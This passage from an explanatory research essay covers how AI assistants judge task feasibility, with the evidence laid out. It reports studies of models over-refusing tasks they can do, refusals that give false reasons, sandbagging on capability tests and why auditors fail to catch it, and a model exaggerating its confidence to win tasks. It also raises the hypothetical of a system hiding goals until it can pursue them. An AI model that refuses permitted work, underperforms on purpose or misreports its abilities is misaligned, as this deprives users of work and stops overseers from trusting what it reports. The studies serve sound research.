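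The final reward should come from checking the finished file. If a simulated user rated the conversation before the book was due, an assistant could earn full marks just by promising to deliver it. Checking the files is also likely to be harder than running the attempts. Five attempts at each of 2,260 tasks would cost about $800, at the seven cents per run reported earlier for coding agents. A program can check a maths answer against the key, but a family history would have to be checked by someone who knows the family.

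## What can go wrong if assistants learn to decline early?

An assistant that learns to decline impossible tasks may also start declining tasks it could do. Users and developers can easily miss this, because a wrong refusal looks much like a correct one.

### Denying abilities it has

Adding a tool can be enough to cause over-refusal. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly without tools, but only 63.5% when they had a tool for a related purpose, such as looking up current astronomical data.

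Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, from 99.4% to 23.4%. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It called the tool in 7.8% of cases, so unnecessary tool calls explain little of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell to 38.0%, but it called the tool in 76% of cases, so its failures were partly due to unnecessary calls. The scores of GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast barely fell.

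The models are older, and the questions are much simpler than a planning task. The result still matters because a feasibility check directs the assistant's attention to its tools. An assistant with an image generator and a file assembler might conclude that it can only make pictures and files, and decline to write a family history.

A short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. On questions that did need the tool, the average also rose, from about 80% to 88%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Instructions can also increase over-refusal, as the card that Tang and colleagues tested did.

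Training an assistant to decline can do more damage than giving it an extra tool. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching Llama 3.1 8B to say that it doesn't know. They trained it on factual questions and also tested it on multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | Factual: correct | Factual: declined | Factual: wrong | Science: correct | Science: declined |
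|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 81.7% | 0.3% |
| Examples relabelled "I don't know" | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 87.8% |
| +1 if correct, 0 if declined, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 71.9% | 18.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 80.0% | 9.1% |

On factual questions, relabelling cut wrong answers by 37 percentage points and right answers by 14. If each wrong answer avoided saved a user 20 minutes and each right answer lost wasted an hour, as in the earlier example, users would lose slightly more time than they saved. The loss was much larger on the science questions, where the model had been getting four in five right and declined almost nine in ten after training.

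The KARL row shows that this loss is avoidable, at least on short questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also reports that a small model trained to abstain became more accurate on answerable questions.

An assistant that learns to decline early can also decline tasks it could have done, and a developer who counts only the failures that declining would have prevented will not see this. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline when the text they have to answer from is flawed. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

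### Why a wrong "I can't" goes unnoticed

A user discovers a false promise when the promised file doesn't arrive, but she would discover a wrong refusal only by asking the same assistant again, and the refusal has given her a reason not to. If another assistant does the job, she still doesn't know whether the first one could have.

The reason an assistant gives for declining may mislead the user. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues examined, a model refused to collect data from a website on the grounds that this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. In fact, it couldn't collect the data because it had no internet access. A user who believed the explanation might have dropped a legitimate project when she could have run a program to collect the data herself.

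The developer has a similar problem, because she can check results only when the assistant attempts a task. If it declines every illustrated book, its records will never show that it could have made some of them.

The best remedy is to attempt some declined tasks anyway. If an assistant tried 200 randomly chosen tasks it had declined and completed none, wrong refusals would probably make up less than about 1.5% of its refusals. The attempts would cost $14 at the seven cents per run reported earlier for coding agents. This method works only for tasks that need nothing more from the user. For a family history, the developer would have to use test cases that already include the photographs and preferences.

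### When abilities change after training

After an update to the model or its tools, what the assistant learned about its abilities may be out of date. If the update makes it worse at illustrated books, it may accept books it can no longer make, but users will at least complain. After an improvement, it may keep declining books it could now make, perhaps without anyone noticing.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on this kind of lag. The researchers used versions of three open models saved at different points in training. They taught the early versions to state their confidence in answers to trivia questions, then applied what those versions had learned to later ones. For comparison, they trained the later versions directly. The table gives AUROC for all the questions and for "changed" questions,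 which one later version answered correctly and another did not.

| Model | All questions, early training | All questions, direct training | Changed questions, early training | Changed questions, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Marin 8B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

Confidence learned early still worked fairly well overall, but it did worse on changed questions, where an up-to-date judgement matters most. For the largest model, assuming that the more recent version was right would have scored 0.71, slightly better than the early training.

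An overall test can hide this problem. When Wang and colleagues copied an early version's confidence scores onto later versions, the scores had an AUROC of at least 0.83 across all the trivia questions. But they were at chance on questions whose outcome had changed between versions, because a copied score can't reflect a change. Developers should therefore check the scores separately on tasks whose outcome differs between releases.

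Training on several early versions at once (as in the table) instead of one raised Marin's score on changed questions from 0.64 to 0.81, but barely affected the other two models. The experiments covered only facts and confidence in an answer already given, so the lag could be larger or smaller for forecasts about long tasks.

Yang and colleagues found a related problem when they paired one model's self-assessment with another's abilities. Qwen3-1.7B accepted almost exactly the share of problems it could solve when it used the judgement it had learned for itself. With the judgement trained for the stronger Qwen3-8B, it accepted a share 11 percentage points too high. A developer who swaps in a cheaper model but keeps the old feasibility check could make the same mistake.

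The assistant can't reliably update its judgement by grading itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that learn from their own ratings of their pictures. As a generator changed, agreement between its rater, which was kept fixed, and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the rater on its own labels brought agreement back to 0.50 the first time but to only 0.19 the fourth time. New labels have to come from outside the model, for example from tests of finished work.

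The cost of retesting depends mainly on who checks the work. Suppose a developer sorts requests into 20 kinds and makes 100 attempts at each, enough to estimate each success rate to within about ten percentage points. At seven cents per run, the 2,000 attempts cost $140 per release. If a person spends ten minutes checking each result, that adds 333 hours of work. Programs can check code and spreadsheets, so a developer could retest those with every release and retest illustrated books less often. Tools don't need this retesting, as long as the assistant reads its current configuration each time.

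### How a reward can teach avoidance

Developers who train a model to decline usually assign a reward to each outcome. If the rewards are S for success, −F for failure and D for declining, and the chance of success is p, then the average reward for an attempt is p·S − (1 − p)·F. Declining is therefore rewarded more than attempting, on average, whenever p is below (D + F)/(S + F).

| Success | Failure | Declining | Declining pays below |
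|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| +1 | −1/3 | 0 | 25% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 75% |

*TIAR* (2026) points out that the popular scheme in the third row fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. In the earlier cost example, users were better off if the assistant attempted any task with more than a 25% chance of success. An assistant trained with the third row's rewards would learn to decline hard but feasible tasks, those with a 25% to 50% chance of success. The last row shows that even a modest bonus for declining moves the threshold a lot.

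A developer can choose the right threshold and still end up with a model that declines everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining scores 0. Half the questions are easy for the model (95% success) and half are hard (20%). Attempting an easy question earns 0.75 on average and attempting a hard one loses 3, so a model that attempts everything averages −1.125. The best policy is to attempt only the easy questions, which averages 0.375. But a model that becomes less willing to attempt any question, easy or hard, also raises its average, until it declines everything and scores 0. The developer sees the average rise and may think training is going well.

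Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers made it answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions in a control run, the model kept answering the easy ones, so the penalties for hard questions had caused the collapse.

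Once a model almost always declines, it seldom earns the rewards that would teach it to try again. Developers normally also penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues proved that the penalty's corrective effect fades then too, for the same mathematical reason. In their one run with a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the model reached this state just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 training steps.

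Gao and colleagues saw the same thing with the rewards in the third row. In their most extreme run, the model soon declined every question and so stopped learning.

The reinforcement learning described earlier, which compares each response with its group's average, can also change the threshold without the developer noticing. A common version divides each response's difference from the average by how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose 15 of 16 responses decline and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer then scores −3.87 whether the penalty was 1 or 4, and a right answer would have scored +3.87. Because the size of the penalty no longer affects the score, a threshold meant to be 80% becomes 50%.

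There are at least two ways to avoid the collapse. KARL rewards declining only when none of the model's sampled answers to a question is right, and penalizes it otherwise. In its first phase, it also rewards only correct answers on half the training data. This kept accuracy up. However, KARL counts a question as solvable if any attempt succeeds, which has the drawback described earlier for users who get only one attempt.

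Che and colleagues instead required the model to answer every question during training, and rewarded it for correct answers and accurate confidence. The developer applied a confidence threshold only after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. This approach seems better for planning assistants, which may need a different threshold for each kind of task.

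### When self-knowledge raises risk

Barkan and colleagues argue that judging its own abilities accurately can also make an AI system more dangerous. If someone uses an agent for a cyberattack, a failed step may expose the attack, so an agent that can predict failure is more useful to the attacker. Similarly, a system with goals its developers didn't intend could behave well until it found an opportunity to pursue them that was likely to succeed.

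For now, overconfidence provides some protection, since an overconfident agent will often try and fail where people can notice. That protection may not last, because several models in the contract experiment became more selective after failing. A companion article, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, estimated that models' forecasts were already good enough to affect risk in simplified scenarios. The estimate is rough because it used ordinary programming tasks as a stand-in for harmful ones.

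Users can benefit without the assistant having all of this self-knowledge. An assistant that checks whether it has an email tool learns almost nothing about whether a difficult and harmful action would succeed. Forecasts of reliability are a greater concern. A developer could have a separate program make them from records of ordinary tasks, such as how often similar books came out right. If the model itself is trained to make these forecasts, the skill is harder to confine to ordinary tasks. When Yang and colleagues taught self-assessment on maths, decisions about programming also improved.

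Even so, preventing assistants from recognizing their limits seems a poor safeguard. Users would keep spending evenings on tasks the assistant can't do, and agent developers have strong commercial reasons to improve models' forecasts of their own success anyway. It would be more useful to measure how well each new model predicts its success at dangerous tasks, which Barkan and colleagues propose as further research.

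### Can anyone tell an honest "I can't" from a strategic one?

An AI system might also understate its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring.

Poor self-knowledge makes it harder for a model to fake a low score convincingly. Suppose a model can answer 50% of the questions on a test but estimates that it can answer 80%, and it aims to score 40%. It deliberately fails half the questions and scores 25%, which may be low enough to look suspicious. With an accurate estimate of its ability, it would have scored 40%.

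Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether experts could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide their ability on certain tests. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours examining the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. When the second team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

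Training on a single correct example of the task did restore both sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. The first team had also set out to fool the second, and a model that learned to hold back by accident might be easier or harder to catch.

Neuropsychologists use another test to detect people who feign memory loss. Someone who truly can't answer 100 two-choice questions will get about 50 right by guessing. A score of 35 or lower would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers, so the test failed to catch them.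 *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats that preference as a clue that a model is underperforming on purpose, but warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate an honest pattern of answers.

Asking a model whether it is sandbagging doesn't reliably show whether it is. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models that hadn't been trained to sandbag 11 yes-or-no questions about it. Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six questions and Llama 3.3 70B on three, while three other models made no false confessions.

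If an assistant says it has no email tool, anyone with access to its configuration can check. But if it says it can't reliably lay out a long book, nobody can tell from that reply alone whether the statement is honest, mistaken or deliberately false. Making it attempt the layout only partly settles the question, because a success would show that the refusal was wrong but not why, and a failure could be either real or faked.

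For everyday requests, an honest mistake is the more likely explanation. In Paturi and colleagues' experiment, a few sentences of clarification restored most of the missing answers, as one would expect if the models had misunderstood what their tools were for.

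## What should an assistant say and do when feasibility is uncertain?

Besides accepting or declining, an assistant that doubts whether it can do a task can warn the user, offer to do a smaller version, try the riskiest part first, or pass the task to a stronger system or a person.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The assistant lacks something essential, and no smaller version would be useful | Little if the assistant is right, but a missed result if it is wrong |
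| Warn and continue | Failure is possible, and the user can judge whether the risk is worth taking | A minute or two of reading, plus her effort if the task fails |
| Offer a smaller version | One part is impossible and the rest is still useful | The missing part, which she does herself or gives up |
| Try the riskiest part | Most of the doubt concerns one part that the assistant can test cheaply | A few minutes and perhaps some material |
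| Hand over | Another system or person is more likely to succeed | Money, waiting and explaining the task again |

The assistant can combine these. In the family-history example, it offered a download instead of an email, then made sample pages to test the layout.

When an assistant declines a task, it should give the reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 paper on how models refuse, summarises user studies in which brief denials frustrated people more than replies that gave information or directed them elsewhere. Giving a reason may also prevent an argument. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified how users replied to assistants in 489,283 real exchanges. When users were looking for information, refusals were more closely associated with disputing the answer than with asking for evidence. O'Brien and colleagues saw users persist after a model said it lacked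 an ability, which may be rational if they know that models make things up. A specific reason, such as "I have no email tool in this chat", gives users something to check.

A smaller version of the task helps only if the assistant says what is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of safety refusals, includes a style called partial compliance, in which the model gives general information without saying that it is withholding anything. That may soften the refusal of a dangerous request, but if an assistant did the same with a family history, the user would have to discover for herself that chapters were missing.

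How much a trial is worth depends on the effort that would follow it. Suppose a trial takes five minutes of the user's time, catches 80% of the tasks that would fail, and never rules out one that would succeed. If the task would then take her 20 minutes, the trial saves time on average when the chance of success is below about 69%. If she would spend three hours scanning photographs, the trial saves time on average even when the chance of success is 96%.

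Users may want a preview for other reasons too. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students gave everyday tasks to an agent. They tended to regret delegating when it acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. The action they most wanted to approve was sending email, which is also the last step of the family history.

### Knowing when to hand over

Before handing a task over, an assistant has to judge whether it would fail at the task itself and whether the alternative is worth the resources it uses. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, found that a model was much better at the first judgement than the second. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt 4,181 competition maths problems in four ways. These are the results on the 423 problems they set aside for testing.

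| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Several agents deliberating | 88.9% | 622,100 |

The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.885 when given after a direct attempt and 0.859 when given before answering. Both are far above the scores of around 0.6 for long software tasks described earlier. However, maths problems are shorter, and for the forecasts made after an attempt, the model could also see a difficulty rating, which a user's request would not include.

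The same confidence was a poor predictor of which compute-heavy method would help. On 8.8% of problems, the planner, executor and reviewer succeeded where the two methods that used less compute failed. When the researchers used low confidence to pick out these problems, the average precision (roughly, the share of picks that were correct) was only 17%, about twice what random picks would achieve. For the 4.2% of problems that only deliberation solved, the average precision was 10%.

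When the model chose the method itself, it solved 73.8% of problems and used 71,300 tokens on average. Always using self-correction would have solved more problems with fewer tokens. A simple rule kept the direct attempt if the model's confidence beforehand was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% with 45,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues present the rule as an efficient option, and it does beat letting the model choose, but it performed almost the same as self-correcting every time, so the forecasts made little difference.

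However, always picking the cheapest method that worked would have solved 92.4% of the problems for about a sixth of the cost of using deliberation on all of them.

An assistant may therefore have good reason to doubt that it can lay out a long book, but not know whether the best alternative is a stronger model, a team of agents or a human designer. It can describe the options and their prices and let the user choose. However, in the experiment described above, an early offer of human help made highly involved customers angrier.

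### Microsoft's guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 design recommendations into 18 guidelines for Microsoft. The first, "Make clear what the system can do", corresponds to hard limits, and the second, to make clear how well it can do it, corresponds to reliability limits. The tenth, "Scope services when in doubt", covers scaling back the service.

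Forty-nine design practitioners tried the guidelines on 20 products, including voice assistants and navigation apps. The study showed that the guidelines were relevant to many kinds of product, but it didn't test whether products that follow them serve users better.

The tenth guideline is narrower than its title suggests, because it applies when the system is uncertain about the user's goals. In the example from Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a phone assistant asks which of two people named Bill to call. It is clarifying the request, not checking its own ability. But Amershi and colleagues also merged an earlier guideline about falling back to a human into this one, and Microsoft now lists "Fall back to other strategies" among the ways to apply it. An assistant that offers a download because it can't send email extends this idea to its own limits.

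The first two guidelines apply when someone starts using a product. *How to build effective human-AI interaction* (Nushi, Amershi and colleagues) acknowledges two problems with informing users then. Developers often can't say exactly which questions a general assistant can answer, and most people don't read documentation. An assistant can avoid both by mentioning a limit when it replies to a request that the limit affects.

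Users may want to hear about limits even sooner. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental-health support from chatbots, wanted chatbots to explain their capabilities and limits before any refusal.

### Experiments on describing limits

Haupt and Rozumowski (2021), in *Active expectation management in chatbot conversations*, tested whether it helps to describe a customer-service chatbot's limitations. They assigned 346 participants to different versions of a conversation and measured satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Managing expectations partly made up for the chatbot's failure. The effect depended on the type of message but not on its position in the conversation. Timing may still matter in a planning conversation, because a user who learns late that the assistant can't do the task has wasted work as well as being disappointed.

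Three more experiments compared a chatbot's replies after it failed to understand a request. The chatbot only apologized, asked the user to be understanding about its limited abilities, or asked the user to rephrase more simply.

In the first, 178 participants imagined asking an electronics shop's chatbot about a camera. On a scale from 1 to 7, average satisfaction was 1.79 after the bare apology, 2.60 after the appeal for understanding and 2.93 after the request to rephrase. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Both messages helped, but participants were still dissatisfied, so the wording didn't make up for the lack of a working result.

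In the second experiment, 237 participants imagined booking a restaurant table. After the first failure, the request to rephrase made the chatbot seem more competent. After a second failure, another request to rephrase no longer had this effect, but the appeal for understanding still made the chatbot seem warmer. If the second attempt succeeded, the earlier message no longer affected satisfaction.

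In the third, 249 participants imagined ordering a pizza. When the user had given a vague address ("to my home"), asking them to rephrase made the chatbot seem competent, which raised satisfaction. It had no such effect when the chatbot failed to recognise a proper street address. Users seem to accept extra work when the problem is in what they wrote.

Those chatbots failed because they didn't understand a request, so a simpler sentence might have solved the problem. A current assistant can understand a request perfectly but have no email tool to carry it out, and rewording the request won't change that. It can then produce a convincing promise instead of an error message. The participants in the three experiments were also reading about imaginary failures and had put no work of their own into the task. Suggesting a next step that could help is probably still valuable with current assistants.

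In a more recent experiment with real language models, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three creative tasks with a GPT or Claude model (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*). Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, made it sound stronger than it was, or made it sound weaker. Before using the model, people who read the stronger description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who read the weaker one. The gap narrowed as people used the model but did not close.

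The description had no significant effect on the quality of the work. People's opinions of the model changed according to whether it had met their expectations, and not detectably according to how good their results were. A developer shouldn't judge a warning by satisfaction alone, since lowering expectations could raise ratings without saving anyone time. The participants also had to use the model they were given. A user who can take her family history to a designer instead may do so after hearing an accurate description, which can change the result.

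### Should it give a percentage?

Users may not know what a confidence percentage refers to, even though it looks precise. Nushi and colleagues give the example of a photo caption that a system is 80% confident in, where the listener can't tell which part might be wrong. Similarly, if an assistant says it is 70% sure it can produce a family history book, the user doesn't know whether to expect a few misplaced captions or no book at all. Nushi and colleagues also point out that people hardly distinguish 75% from 76%, so a rough level of confidence may be enough.

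*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how people respond to stated uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on four of them. Some saw no uncertainty information, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

The single score made people less confident in their own answers but didn't change how likely they were to agree with the model. Word-by-word shading made them agree with it more. Scores for each step led them to check less themselves, as if the scores were a substitute. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard, or because the scores came from the model itself and were of little use.

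These scores described finished answers, whereas a feasibility forecast helps someone decide whether to begin. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied a more similar decision, whether to delegate to an AI. People were more likely to delegate when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. When they got new evidence, they changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A user who starts out sure that an assistant can make her book may therefore give too little weight to one cautious sentence.

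A forecast may also be dishonest. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, studied an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if the agent fails. The user can instead do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. The researchers put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge could not explain any exaggeration. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

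They also proved that consistent honesty is not an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user believes that every report is honest, she blames a failure on bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without harming its reputation. By their estimate, the model's reports destroyed 68% of the value delegation could have created. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because she could no longer use its reports to tell good prospects from bad ones.

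Few assistants collect a fee for each task they accept, but a developer who rewards a model for keeping users engaged could create a similar incentive to accept tasks. Until a developer has tested an assistant's forecasts against results, the assistant should probably describe the specific risk instead of giving a numerical probability.

### When users stop reading warnings

Users can't learn anything about their particular task from a warning that appears on everything. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases and then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their answer 15.9% of the time when the advice carried the standard warning and 15.3% when it didn't. They mostly ignored the advice either way, so there was little trust for the warning to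 reduce, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Users may pay less attention to a general disclaimer each time the assistant repeats it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research that found this effect with security warnings, and recommends warning people only about consequential problems. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) says users may read a general disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the assistant more.

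This changes how often an assistant should warn. In the earlier example, a warning was worthwhile whenever the chance of success was below 91%, assuming users acted on every correct warning. If they act on half of them, the threshold falls to 83%, and if they act on one in ten, it falls to 50%. An assistant that warns about every small doubt therefore makes its more important warnings less useful.

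Users may respond better when an assistant states a specific doubt. In Biswas and Lin's data, when users wanted technical help, uncertain language in an answer was more closely associated with users asking for support or confirmation than with them disputing the answer. The data can't show that the wording caused this, because uncertain answers also differ from confident ones in other ways.

### Saying it before the user decides

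An assistant may have the relevant information and still not mention it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. The shop's system can cancel only whole orders. One version of the agent said so, and the customer kept the order. Another version, which had to write private notes before each step, left out the rule and asked for the reason for cancelling. The customer confirmed the cancellation without knowing that it would affect the other items.

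The researchers then told agents to disclose constraints, options and consequences before asking the user to decide. Among agents that had to write private notes, the success rate rose from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the notes, the gains were 2.8 and 0.2 points. These are older models and the gains are modest, but the instruction is very easy to add.

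For the family history, the user makes her first decision when she starts answering questions. A vague opening reply might be:

> I'd love to help with your family history! I can make mistakes, and some features may be limited. Which branches of the family should we include, how far back should we go, and what tone would you like?

A more useful one would be:

> I can't email the book next Friday, because I have no email tool here and I can't act unless you write to me. I can make a print-ready file that you can download and send. I'm not yet sure I can lay out a long illustrated book without mistakes, so I'd like to test that before you scan all your photographs. Would a download work? If so, how many relatives do you want to include, does each one need a full page, and what is the printer's page limit?

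The first reply is polite and contains nothing false, but its warning would fit any request, and its questions suggest that the user will get the book. The second identifies the blocked step, what the assistant can do now and what remains uncertain. It includes only questions whose answers could affect whether the book is possible. It gives no percentage because the assistant has no tested forecast, and the trial will soon provide better evidence.

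No published experiment appears to have compared replies like these. The second takes longer to read and might lead some users to give up on a book the assistant could have made. The test should happen well before Friday so that the user has time to find a designer if it fails.
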